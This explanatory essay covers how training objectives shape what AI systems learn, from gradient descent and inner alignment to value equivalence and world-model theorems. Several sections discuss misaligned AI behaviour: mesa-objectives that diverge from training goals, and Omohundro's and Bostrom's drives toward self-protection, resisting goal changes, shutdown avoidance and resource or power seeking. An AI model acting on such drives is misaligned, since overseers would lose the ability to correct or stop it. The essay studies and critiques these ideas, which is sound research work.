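# How training objectives shape what AI systems learn: drives and instrumental concepts

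## What a training objective does, and what counts as a drive

A machine learning system gets most of its abilities from training, not from developers programming them by hand. The developers choose a *training objective*, a quantity they can compute from the system's behaviour, such as its prediction error or expected reward. An algorithm then adjusts the system's internal numbers to reduce or increase that quantity. Whatever improves the score tends to stay, including things the developers never thought of.

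A system that learns to play a card game may form an internal representation of its opponent's cards, because this helps it choose its own. This representation is an *instrumental concept*, which the system uses because it improves performance. The system need not value what the concept represents. The same system may also learn to win as many tricks as possible, because winning tricks usually went with winning the game, and it may keep doing so even in a hand where taking a trick loses the game. This is a *drive*, a learned or built-in tendency to pursue something even when it no longer serves the objective.

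Any training objective raises two questions. The first is which concepts it forces a learner to form, and whether the resulting understanding is useful elsewhere. The second is when something the learner pursues as a means becomes an end in itself. Both questions also apply to animals, with evolution in place of the training algorithm.

### Small steps down a loss surface

Most current systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose output depends on the input and on a long list of adjustable numbers, the *parameters*. If θ is this list, the objective is a function L(θ), the *loss*, which is high when the network does badly. Every setting of the parameters has some loss, so we can picture a landscape where each position is a parameter setting and the height is its loss. This landscape is a literal surface when there are two parameters and only a metaphor when there are billions,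 but the arithmetic is the same.

Training usually starts from a random position. The algorithm, gradient descent, computes how steeply the loss changes with each parameter (the gradient, ∇L) and takes a small step downhill:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here η is the learning rate, which scales each step. Suppose a single parameter w has loss (w − 3)² and starts at 0, with a learning rate of 0.1. The slope at 0 is −6, so the first step moves w to 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the next step moves w to 1.08. The steps shrink as w approaches 3, where the slope and the loss are both zero. In practice, the algorithm estimates the slope from a small batch of examples at each step and repeats the process many times.

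Gradient descent follows only the slope of the loss at the current parameters, so a better solution has no influence if reaching it means first passing through worse ones. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) inferred that a component that helps only in combination with many others will tend to develop late, because each parameter changes so as to improve the objective given the present state of all the others. The loss also depends almost entirely on the network's outputs. Two networks that give the same outputs on the training examples get the same score, however different they are inside, apart from coarse penalties that some developers add for things like large parameter values.

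Kinds of training differ in what they score. In *supervised learning*, each input comes with a correct answer, and the loss measures how far the network's output is from it. *Next-token prediction*, the first stage in training a language model, works the same way, except that the correct answer is whatever comes next in the text. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, 0.5 gives about 0.69, and 1 gives 0. The formula has no term for truth or good sense, so they affect the loss only as far as they help the network predict the text.

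*Reinforcement learning* does without correct answers. The system, here usually called an agent, acts in some environment, and the training process assigns a number, the *reward*, to what it does. The objective is the total reward the agent can expect. Since nobody knows which action would have been best, the algorithm has to work from what the agent happened to try. In the simplest methods, after the agent has taken action a in situation s and collected reward R, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction

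R ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to that action. A high reward thus makes the action more probable in similar situations. An action that the agent never tries can gain ground only indirectly. Developers of language models commonly use both kinds of training, prediction first and reinforcement afterwards, and the rewards often come from a *reward model*, another network that has learned to score outputs.

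### The objective, the pursued goal and the designer's wish

When people say that a chess program's goal is to win, they may mean that training scored the program on winning, that the finished program pursues winning, or that its designers wanted it to win. Hubinger and colleagues introduced terms to separate these meanings. The *base objective* is the criterion the training algorithm uses to select among possible systems, and the *mesa-objective* is the criterion the trained system uses to select among its own possible outputs. *Outer alignment* is the problem of getting the base objective to match the designers' intentions, and *inner alignment* is the problem of getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective.

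A trained system need not have a mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues call something an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in the bottle, but it does no such search, and neither do most image classifiers. A drive does not have to meet this demanding definition. A tendency can steer a system towards something, and persist after it stops being useful, without any explicit search.

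In their toy example of a mismatch, an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn identical scores, so no gradient step can favour one over the other based on the score. When the agents are then tested in mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects, one walks to the blue door, while another with the same training record navigates just as skilfully to the red objects.

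One reason to expect the second agent is that many objectives match the intended one in any limited set of training situations, but few of them still match it elsewhere. Richer data may not help, because training selects systems by their output. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, with reward given for the light. An agent that maximises button presses and an agent that maximises light will behave identically. The timing of the reward shows that it depends on the lamp, but the trained system need not reflect this.

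Hubinger and colleagues' other main reason to expect a mismatch is that pursuing a proxy can take less computation than pursuing the training objective itself. Humans care directly about food and pain, which are easy to detect and used to go together with reproductive success. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of having offspring twenty years later before it minded the injury. Because humans evolved to mind pain directly, the child doesn't need to do that calculation. Hubinger and colleagues call evolution an evocative analogy that would not survive intense scrutiny, and they say the conditions under which training produces internal optimisers are very poorly understood. Their argument explains how a mismatch could arise, and perhaps makes one likely, but it can't be used to estimate how often one would occur.

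The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued that reward in reinforcement learning is not, in general, the optimisation target, although the word "reward" suggests something the agent wants. In the update rule above, R only scales a change to the parameters, and in the standard set-up the network never receives R as an input when it chooses an action. If a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens whatever computations led it to the bin, which probably concerned rubbish and bins. A robot that cared about the reward itself would give up a tidy room to get it, but the update rule doesn't guarantee that the robot will learn this preference.

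*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum, cites the essayist Gwern's opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments to settle the matter. Turner's argument was about one family of methods, and he has since conceded that language models weaken part of it, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement starts, so reinforcement can strengthen thoughts about reward. He seems to be right about the definition. An algorithm that selects for reward does not automatically produce a system that pursues reward, any more than selecting for red doors in the maze automatically produces a system that pursues doors. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular system pursues its reward.

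Whether learning has stopped also matters. *Two notions of a goal*, a forum essay, points out that after deployment, an agent with a training cut-off only chooses actions, while people learn from feedback as they act. The objective no longer changes a frozen network's behaviour, but it continues to shape an animal's, so a pursuit that is no longer rewarded may fade.

### Means, ends and two opposed uses of "drive"

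A *terminal goal* is an outcome that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of plastic, which people make in large amounts because it is useful, not because they love making it. It adds that in a well-functioning mind, instrumental goals last only as long as they are useful.

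Some instrumental goals serve many different ends. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro illustrated this with a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that (Omohundro, 2016, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*). It would also benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, and *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes the pursuit of such resources as a set of subgoals. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper that started the discussion, lists self-improvement, self-protection, protecting one's own goals from modification, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. Omohundro called these drives because they are "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

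The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea as the *instrumental convergence thesis* in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to this thesis, several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips.

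Bostrom disliked the word "drive". He wrote that it suggests a psychological tug that willpower sometimes resists, and that nobody would say a typical person has a drive to fill out a tax return, although filing taxes serves almost anything a person might want to do. Omohundro's drives are also means that a capable agent would give up as soon as they stopped helping, whereas a drive in the ordinary sense persists even when it no longer helps. In the website's example, a coffee-fetching robot needs no survival instinct to step out of the way of a truck, because it can't deliver coffee if it is destroyed. But if self-sacrifice were the best way to get the coffee delivered, the same robot might sacrifice itself more readily than a human would. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* similarly describes two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker might destroy itself to let the stronger pursue the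 goal alone, though an agent with an ordinary drive to survive would hesitate.

The strongest formal results linking what is useful to an agent with what it will do assume that the agent picks the best strategy for its goals. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions, with an agent whose utility is the sum of the values it places on each region's final state. Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region and can gather resources there without lasting loss. Extra resources never remove an option, so gathering them does at least as well as leaving the region alone, and does better whenever the best plan for the other regions needs those resources. The theorem applies only to an agent defined as taking whichever feasible strategy has the highest utility, so it doesn't cover one that chooses its plans in some other way.

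In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) splits Bostrom's thesis into the claim that certain things would help to achieve many goals and the claim that many agents will pursue those things. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Turner, who proved some of the best-known theorems about power-seeking, makes a compatible point about plans. The world determines which plans are available and how likely each is to succeed, but which one a system adopts depends on how it generates and ranks plans. A system with a firm rule against lying will accept a lower chance of success to avoid lying.

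This does not refute Omohundro or Bostrom, since an agent with one open-ended goal and nothing to weigh against it would behave much as they describe. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal but doubts that it predicts much, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing the agent's goals. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If something would be useful to a trained system, that is a reason to check whether the system pursues it, but it doesn't establish that the system does.

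### Testing for a drive

The test is whether the system still pursues the thing in question when doing so no longer serves the objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner. When the easiest dust to collect is on the floor, the robot cleans the floor and scores well, but near a potted plant it may vacuum up the soil. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

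In the repainted maze, an agent may walk to a red object because it pursues redness, or because it mistakenly takes redness as a sign of a door. Only the first is a drive. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs evidence that the agent can recognise a blue door, or has to let it find out that the red object leads nowhere and watch whether it goes back. Further training in the new setting can also distort the result, since the update rule may remove the tendency while the experimenter is measuring it. If the agent's goal coincides with the objective in every setting the experimenter has tried, the test cannot show which of the two the agent pursues.

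A *habit* is a behaviour that a context triggers, and it can be mistaken for a drive. A system acting from habit does not work around obstacles to achieve its usual result. For example, an agent that always turned left at the first junction in training may turn left again when the door has moved to the right. If a wall blocks the left-hand passage, an agent with only a habit will bump into it or wander off, whereas an agent pursuing something on the left will look for another way round. Persistence alone is therefore weak evidence of a drive, and looking for detours makes the evidence much stronger.

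### Looking inside: probes and interventions

Behaviour is a poor guide to which concepts a system has learned, because it can often get the right answer in more than one way. So researchers also examine a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A *probe* is a small model trained to read a given concept from these activations. Researchers run the network on many inputs for which they already know the correct reading, such as whether a red object is in view, and record the activations. They fit the probe to some of these records and test it on the rest. The most common kind of probe computes only a weighted sum of the activations, because a more elaborate one might work out the concept itself from simpler information, and its success would then reflect what the probe had learned rather than what the network had. Researchers can also fit the same kind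 of probe to an untrained network, and if it does about as well, training did little to make the concept readable.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in a readable form, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers *intervene* by altering the activations mid-computation. For instance, they might push the activations in the direction that the probe associates with "no red object", let the rest of the computation run, and see whether the output changes as it would if the red object were gone. If it does, the representation plays a causal part in the behaviour. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information in a second place, and a large intervention can push the activations into a state that no real input would produce.

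Neither method can show that a system values what it represents. Erasing "red" might well stop the maze agent whether it pursues red things or uses redness to find doors. The methods do help with the behavioural test, since a probe for "door" can indicate whether the agent registers the blue door it walks past. They also provide the main evidence in disputes over whether a network has a *world model*, an internal model of its surroundings. Some researchers use the term for a record of the current state of things, others for an account of how states change, and a probe that finds a record of the current state does not establish that the network represents how states change.

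### What "narrow" can mean

"Narrow" can mean several things in the claim that narrow training produces broad understanding. An objective is narrow when it scores only one thing, as next-token prediction does, even though the text to be predicted may cover nearly every subject. A domain is narrow when it has few kinds of object and few rules, as a board game does, however many games the system plays. Training data are narrow when the examples cover only a small part of what the system could encounter. *Fine-tuning*, which trains an already trained model further on a smaller and more specific task, often uses narrow data, though the model may already have been trained on much of the internet.

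Whether a model was trained from scratch or fine-tuned affects what a result is evidence for. If a network starts from random parameters, sees only records of one game, and turns out to represent the position on the board, the concept must have come from those records. If a language model gets better at unrelated tasks after fine-tuning on one kind of problem, that is *transfer*, improvement on tasks other than the trained one. But the relevant understanding may already have been there, and fine-tuning may only have made the model more likely to use it. Determining whether fine-tuning added the understanding requires a comparison with the model before fine-tuning.

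## A paperclip maximiser and the concept of a dog

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined machine whose only goal is to make more paperclips. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky first described it on a mailing list. The machine makes itself more intelligent only because this helps it make more paperclips. The story assumes that a system with this goal could come to understand the world well.

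A LessWrong post written after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020 questioned that assumption. Its author, who expressed low confidence, compared making paperclips with playing the board game Go. Nearly every stone and every possible move affects who wins, so a Go program trained only to win gets useful feedback about the whole board. The natural world is far larger, and most of what a paperclip maker's sensors pick up is only remotely connected to paperclips. The author concluded that a system with only this goal would never form the concept of a dog.

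The post contrasted such goal-anchored systems with systems that learn to model their surroundings without a particular task. Its examples were GPT-3, which learned to predict text, and the human brain. In the author's simplified account, the neocortex models the world while older regions push it towards food and sex. Such a system would learn about dogs because dogs are part of what it models, but its developers would have trouble giving it a goal. They can't tell it to portray humans favourably before training, because it has no concept of a human yet, and after training they can't find where to insert the rule among GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. The author thought they would have to rely on looser "pressures", such as filtering the output for hostile words, which would influence the system roughly as hunger influences a person but would not guarantee the result.

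Two claims support the conclusion that a paperclip maximiser would not learn the concept of a dog. The first is that a system can make paperclips perfectly well without the concept, and the second is that gradient descent would fail to find the concept even if it helped. Each claim needs its own test, because a system might need the concept and still never learn it.

### What a paperclip maker can ignore

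Reinforcement learning has an exact criterion for which differences between situations an agent can ignore. Let R(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that the next state is s′. We sort the states into classes, and may put s₁ and s₂ in the same class C if, for every action a and every class C′,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

Σ P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ P(s′ | s₂, a), summing over the states s′ in C′.

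In words, two states can share a class only if every action gives the same reward in both and the same chance of reaching each class. Researchers call this relation *bisimulation*, and replacing states with classes is one form of *state abstraction*. Although the definition uses the classes to define themselves, we can find them with a simple procedure. We start with all states in one class and split it wherever the rewards differ. We then split classes wherever the chances of reaching the current classes differ, and repeat this until no more splits are necessary.

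In a simple example, a factory's state records whether a power cable is intact and whether a dog is in the yard. A broken cable stops production, so the procedure uses the difference in rewards to separate states with an intact cable from states with a broken one. If the dog is harmless, its presence changes neither the rewards nor the chance that the cable breaks, and the procedure stops with two classes. An agent that knows only about the cable can then earn as much reward as one that also knows about the dog. If the dog sometimes chews the cable, the chance of reaching the "broken" class is higher when the dog is present, so the procedure separates the states with a dog from those without one.

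In the second case, the agent needs the concept of a cable-chewer, which is close to but not the same as the concept of a dog. It would group a fox that chewed cables at the same rate with the cable-chewing dogs, and a dog too old to chew with the empty yard. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) traces a similar idea to the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that we group different objects as cups because they all serve the purpose of drinking. In the paper's example of someone choosing a route to the park, all the routes that get there are equivalent if only arriving matters, but if the walker also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café form a separate group.

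An objective determines which distinctions are useful to a system, but the world may make some categories easier to learn than others. Dogs look and behave alike, so a network might find it easier to recognise dogs than a varied group of animals that chew cables. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago website, discusses the hypothesis that basic features of the world lead almost any cognitive system to similar concepts. It argues that an advanced system's concept of an everyday object would probably stay close to ours, provided the system had learned to pick out such objects. The LessWrong post disputes that it would learn to pick them out.

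The essay also says that a paperclip maximiser must have paperclips in its world model, because its utility function counts them. This is true of an agent that judges its own plans by how many paperclips they would produce. A network that was only scored on paperclips during training may not need even that concept, as long as its actions produce paperclips.

### More policies and value functions, fewer adequate models

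Bisimulation says which states an agent can merge. A related idea says how wrong a model of the world can be without affecting the agent's planning. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) start from a standard planning calculation, the Bellman update. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions, and a *value function* v assigns each state an estimate of the reward still to come. The update improves the estimate for state s by looking one step ahead:

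T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

Here the policy chooses the action A, the model supplies the reward r and the next state S′, E is the average over chance, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets.

Suppose the real dog spends half its time in the north yard and half in the south, while a model always puts it in the north. If v depends only on the cable and the stock of paperclips, this error doesn't affect any update, and a planner using the model does as well as one using the truth. If the agent must also keep the dog fed, and the bowl is in the south yard, the value function for feeding depends on where the dog is. The faulty model then gives wrong updates and is no longer adequate.

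Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies or value functions can only shrink this set. If it has to cover all policies and all functions, the set contains only a perfect model, or nothing when no perfect model is available. For a finite world with known rewards, they also bounded how much freedom is left. With |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent value functions, the set of adequate transition models has at most

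|S| ( |S||A| − mk )

dimensions. In a world of 10 states and 2 actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 180 free numbers. With two independent policies and five independent value functions, the bound is 100. With ten value functions it is 0, and only the true table remains.

So the claim that a paperclip maximiser can do without the concept of a dog has a sound formal basis. For a narrow enough set of policies and value functions, models that put the dog in the wrong place work as well as an accurate model, and some models with no dog at all may too. Grimm and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because an agent with limited capacity can use it for what affects its plans. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), says that the earlier work showed how to learn models that ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

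Two qualifications weaken the post's conclusion. First, value equivalence permits a model to leave out the dog but doesn't require it to, and a large network with spare capacity may represent many things that its score doesn't depend on. Second, one final goal can involve many value functions, because the value of a state depends on what the agent will do next, so each policy the agent tries during training has its own value function. These functions depend on the dog only if it affects the paperclips or if the policy reacts to it, but a model has to capture more to fit all of them than to fit just one.

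### What MuZero's model leaves out

MuZero, a DeepMind program, comes close to the goal-anchored system described in the post. It plans with a model it learned without having to predict what it would see next, and it achieved state-of-the-art results on Atari video games and superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi.

One part of MuZero turns the current observation into a list of numbers, its internal state. A second part takes an internal state and a possible action, and computes the next internal state and a predicted reward. A third takes an internal state and computes its value and a probability for each action. During training, MuZero runs this model several steps ahead along a sequence of actions that it took. At each step, the loss compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted action probabilities with the choices that a longer search favoured, and the predicted value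 with the rewards that followed plus an estimate of the rest. The loss has no term for reconstructing the screen or the board, so it does not push MuZero to represent an on-screen object that affects none of the three targets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this kind of world model "a task-relevant misspecification", meaning that it is correct about value even where it is wrong about the observations.

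In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether MuZero's model is even correct about value. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each agent's model predicted with those the real environment gave. The predictions were very accurate for about one step ahead, but the errors grew as the model predicted further ahead, even though the tests covered only the agent's usual behaviour and no more steps than were used in training.

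The errors were larger for sequences of actions that the agent was unlikely to take. In the two control problems, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later, so an agent could not have discovered those policies by planning alone. To illustrate the problem, He and colleagues removed the learned preferences that normally guide MuZero's search and let it explore all actions evenly. Such a search can still find good plans with a perfect model, but with MuZero's model it did markedly worse on the pole task and failed completely on the other two. The learned preferences seem to help partly by keeping the search to actions for which the model is accurate.

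This supports the suspicion that a model built around one goal predicts poorly in unfamiliar situations. It is weaker evidence about whether a paperclip maximiser would have the concept of a dog, because the three environments were small and deterministic, and the experiment measured errors in predicted reward, not which objects the networks represented. A model can misjudge an unusual sequence of actions because it has seen few like it, whether or not it has a concept for everything on the screen.

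### How much noticing the dog is worth

Whether training could find a useful concept depends on how much, and how visibly, the concept improves the score. In an invented example, a dog occasionally wanders up to the open door of a paperclip factory. If the door stays open, there is a 0.1 chance that the dog chews through a cable, which reduces production by 50 clips. Leaving the door open during a visit therefore loses 0.1 × 50 = 5 clips on average. Shutting it prevents the damage but delays a delivery, which loses 2 clips. A controller that detects the dog and shuts the door saves 5 − 2 = 3 clips per visit. One that can't detect the dog could keep the door shut permanently, but it would then lose 2 clips at every step, so it does better to leave the door open and accept the damage.

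If the chance of chewing were below 0.04, the expected damage would be less than 2 clips. The controller should then leave the door open whether or not it sees a dog, so noticing the dog would not improve its decision. Bisimulation would still distinguish the situations with and without a dog, because the cable is more likely to break when a dog is there. A system may therefore need a concept to forecast its output exactly, but not to decide what to do.

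Suppose the dog comes once in 10,000 steps, with the original value of 0.1. Noticing it then gains 3/10,000 = 0.0003 clips a step on average. If production also fluctuates at random, with a standard deviation of 1 clip a step, two controllers that differ only in whether they notice the dog are very hard to tell apart. Each would have to run for about 89 million steps for the difference between their averages to reach twice its standard error.

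Gradient methods can do better than this because they credit particular actions in particular situations. If the network already has an activation that marks the dog's presence, training only has to determine whether an open door is worse than a shut one when that activation is on. The damage from a visit with the door open averages 5 clips, with a standard deviation of 15, so by the same standard about 100 visits, or a million steps, are enough to show that the average exceeds 2 clips.

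The activation is hard to learn in the first place, because a dog detector with no connection to the door saves no clips, and a tendency to shut the door at random times loses them. Hubinger and colleagues expected components that are useful only together to develop late, so a training run could easily end before these do. The post's claim about training therefore looks plausible for rare events that lose few clips, in a network that starts from random parameters and learns from the clip count alone. It fails if the dog comes every hour or if the cable supplies the whole factory.

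### A connected world and a denser score

The factory example is too limited a test, since little happens there. A machine that wanted to turn much of the planet into paperclips would have to predict what people will do, and people buy things for their dogs, keep them as guards and go to great lengths to protect them. In a connected world, almost everything affects a sufficiently ambitious goal at least a little. This applies the reasoning behind Omohundro's drives to knowledge, and a theorem on general agents makes one version of it exact. The argument is a good answer to the claim that a paperclip maximiser doesn't need the concept of a dog, but a much weaker answer to the claim about training, because training has trouble detecting such small effects.

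A capable enough system could also form the concept of a dog later, when it needed it. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* observes that nobody would have invented the concept of a pawn before chess existed, and that people invent such concepts for new purposes all the time. A paperclip maximiser with the same flexibility wouldn't need to have learned the concept of a dog in training. But training on the clip count would then have to produce that general ability to learn, which is at least as hard as producing the concept itself.

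A more practical remedy is to train the network on more than the clip count. An *auxiliary task* adds a term to the loss, such as the error in predicting the next camera image. A dog crossing the yard changes the image whether or not it touches the cable, so recognising dogs improves the network's predictions on every visit. The network then only has to learn from the clip reward how to connect that recognition to the door, which is the million-step problem rather than the 89-million-step one. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) starts from MuZero to study this kind of combination, and cites earlier evidence that MuZero doesn't generalise perfectly on its own. He et al. also suspect that losses with a richer signal would improve generalisation when data are scarce, though they didn't test this.

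Auxiliary prediction has a drawback when the network is small. Grimm and colleagues proved that the model that best fits the observed transitions can give wrong updates, even when another model in the same class gives the right ones. A small network that has to predict every leaf blowing across the yard may have too little capacity left to represent the cable.

The success of auxiliary tasks would also make the post's distinction between systems with a goal and systems that model the world less clear. Next-token prediction is a training objective too, and gradient descent lowers its loss just as it would lower the loss for a paperclip-making objective. Suppose that in a passage about a dog, a network without the concept of a dog gives the correct next word a probability of 0.001, and a network with the concept gives it 0.1. The loss on that word falls from about 6.9 to 2.3, a reduction of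 4.6. If one word in 10,000 is like this, the average reduction is 0.00046 per word, which looks as negligible as the gain from shutting the door.

Prediction teaches the concept of a dog better than the paperclip objective does, for reasons the averages don't show. The predictor gets the correct word every time, whereas the dog does damage on only one visit in ten. A partial concept also helps the predictor. Raising the correct word's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 lowers the loss by 0.69, so training can build the concept gradually. Knowing about dogs also helps predict text about vets, parks, burglars and children's birthdays. A paperclip objective could share some of these features if clips depended on dogs often and in many ways, and a prediction objective could lack them if the text never mentioned animals. The same abstraction test applies to the text predictor, which can ignore any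 difference that never changes the probability of what comes next. The post's two kinds of system differ in how much of the world affects their score and how directly, but training gives both an objective.

If developers use the two objectives in sequence, as they commonly do with language models, the network already has a representation of dogs when reinforcement begins, so a reward for paperclips doesn't have to create one from scratch. This order of training is also why part of the post's pessimism about steering is out of date. Developers don't need to find "favourable" among billions of parameters, because a reward model can score the outputs and gradient descent can adjust the parameters accordingly. The post was right that this isn't guaranteed to work, since rewarding favourable portrayals of humans may only teach the model to use cheerful adjectives.

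## How many goals it takes to force a model of the world

A paperclip maximiser can have an inaccurate model of the dog because it has only one goal to plan for. Value equivalence suggests that more goals would leave less room for error, but it concerns agents that already plan with a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that an agent may not need a model, because the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour can come from sensing and acting in a loop, without explicit representation.

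In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) concede that later systems have largely supported Brooks, since several that plan without an explicit model handle a wide range of tasks. They then prove that an agent that performs well enough on enough goals has a model of its environment anyway. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can use those choices to calculate how the environment behaves.

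### Ordered sub-goals and a failure rate

The environment in the proof has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed transition probability, P. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal as input instead of a reward, and its policy maps the goal and the history so far to an action.

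The simplest goals specify some states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal combines these as sub-goals in a fixed sequence, and several sequences can be joined with "or". A maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repair steps on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

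The *failure rate* δ compares the agent with the best possible agent, so it allows for bad luck. If the best possible robot would repair the machine or report the fault with probability 0.6, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must do so with probability at least 0.54. The agent must meet this standard for every goal up to depth n.

Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean an estimate of the transition probabilities with a known limit on its error. This is more than the record of the current board that researchers found in Othello-GPT, a network trained on game moves. Zhu (2026) writes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people also call video generators and learned simulators world models, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly.

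### The error shrinks with depth

Theorem 1 covers any agent with a deterministic policy and a failure rate of at most δ on all goals up to depth n, where n is greater than 1. The policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.75 at depth 2, 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. The limit at depth 2 guarantees nothing, because an estimate between 0 and 1 can't miss a true value of 0.5 by more than 0.5. At depth 101, the estimate must be between about 0.43 and 0.57.

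Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if that failure rate holds up to depth 1,001, the limit is again 0.07.

The theorem guarantees less about rare events. Suppose a dog turns up at the factory with probability 0.0001 at each step. At depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.0015, fifteen times the dog's probability, so an agent that treats the dog as impossible could still be within the limit. To guarantee an error of at most half the true probability, the theorem requires goals with nearly 90,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent need only learn a sparse model of the more common transitions.

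### How a choice gives away a probability

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two goals and watching its first action. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with an unknown probability P. An examiner asks the robot either to ring a bell and then push the door ten times, with the door opening at most k times, or to flash a light and then push it ten times, with the door opening more than k times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these goals. After that, it only has to keep going back to the closed door, with no deadline, and the outcome depends on chance. P is therefore the only feature of the environment that affects the robot's best chance of achieving either goal.

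If P is 0.3, the door opens at most twice in ten pushes with probability 0.38, and at most three times with probability 0.65. A perfect agent will therefore flash the light when k is 2 and ring the bell when k is 3. The examiner raises k from 0 and notes where the agent switches. A switch at 3 means P lies between about 0.26 and 0.36, and more pushes would narrow the range. Each push takes two sub-goals, one for reaching and pushing the door and one for the result, so a goal with fifty pushes and the initial signal has depth 101.

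An imperfect agent may switch in slightly the wrong place. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may choose the less likely option only if that option is at least half as likely as the other. In this example it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, but not at 1, where it would be choosing a probability of 0.15 over one of 0.85.

Theorem 2 covers agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach at the next step. Such an agent's policy places no limit on any transition probability, because an observer can't rule out a world where every action has the same effect. In that world any choice is optimal, whether the door always opens or never does. To pursue a one-step goal, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. Its choices can therefore still give a ranking, for example that pushing is at least as likely to open the door as kicking. With goals that involve repeated attempts, an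 observer can turn rankings into numbers by varying the number of successes in the goal until the agent switches its choice.

### Twenty states and five actions

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on records of random wandering between 500 and 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. They used a simpler version of the procedure, in which the robot from the door example would choose between a run of openings and a run of failures.

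For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with goals of depth up to 10 to 0.031 with depths up to 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because deeper goals recovered the agents' own mistakes more exactly.

All the agents broke the theorem's assumptions by failing some goals completely at every depth, which makes δ equal to 1 and the guarantee worthless. The method still worked. The average error fell roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the depth that an agent could handle with an average failure rate of 0.04, much as the theorem predicts for agents that meet its stricter standard. A real system that fails a few goals completely might therefore still yield a good model.

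But each of these agents was designed to build an explicit model from its records and use it to choose actions. The recovery procedure used only those choices, so the experiment is good evidence that an outsider can extract a model from behaviour, but no evidence that a network trained without a model would acquire one, which is the case Brooks's supporters care about.

### Simple tasks that cover everything

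The proof uses only about n composite goals for each transition, so the agent doesn't have to be good at every goal of depth n. Richens and colleagues infer that there are sets of simple tasks which an agent can learn only by acquiring enough knowledge of its world to generalise, in principle, to any task. They offer this as an explanation of how broad abilities could emerge from limited training.

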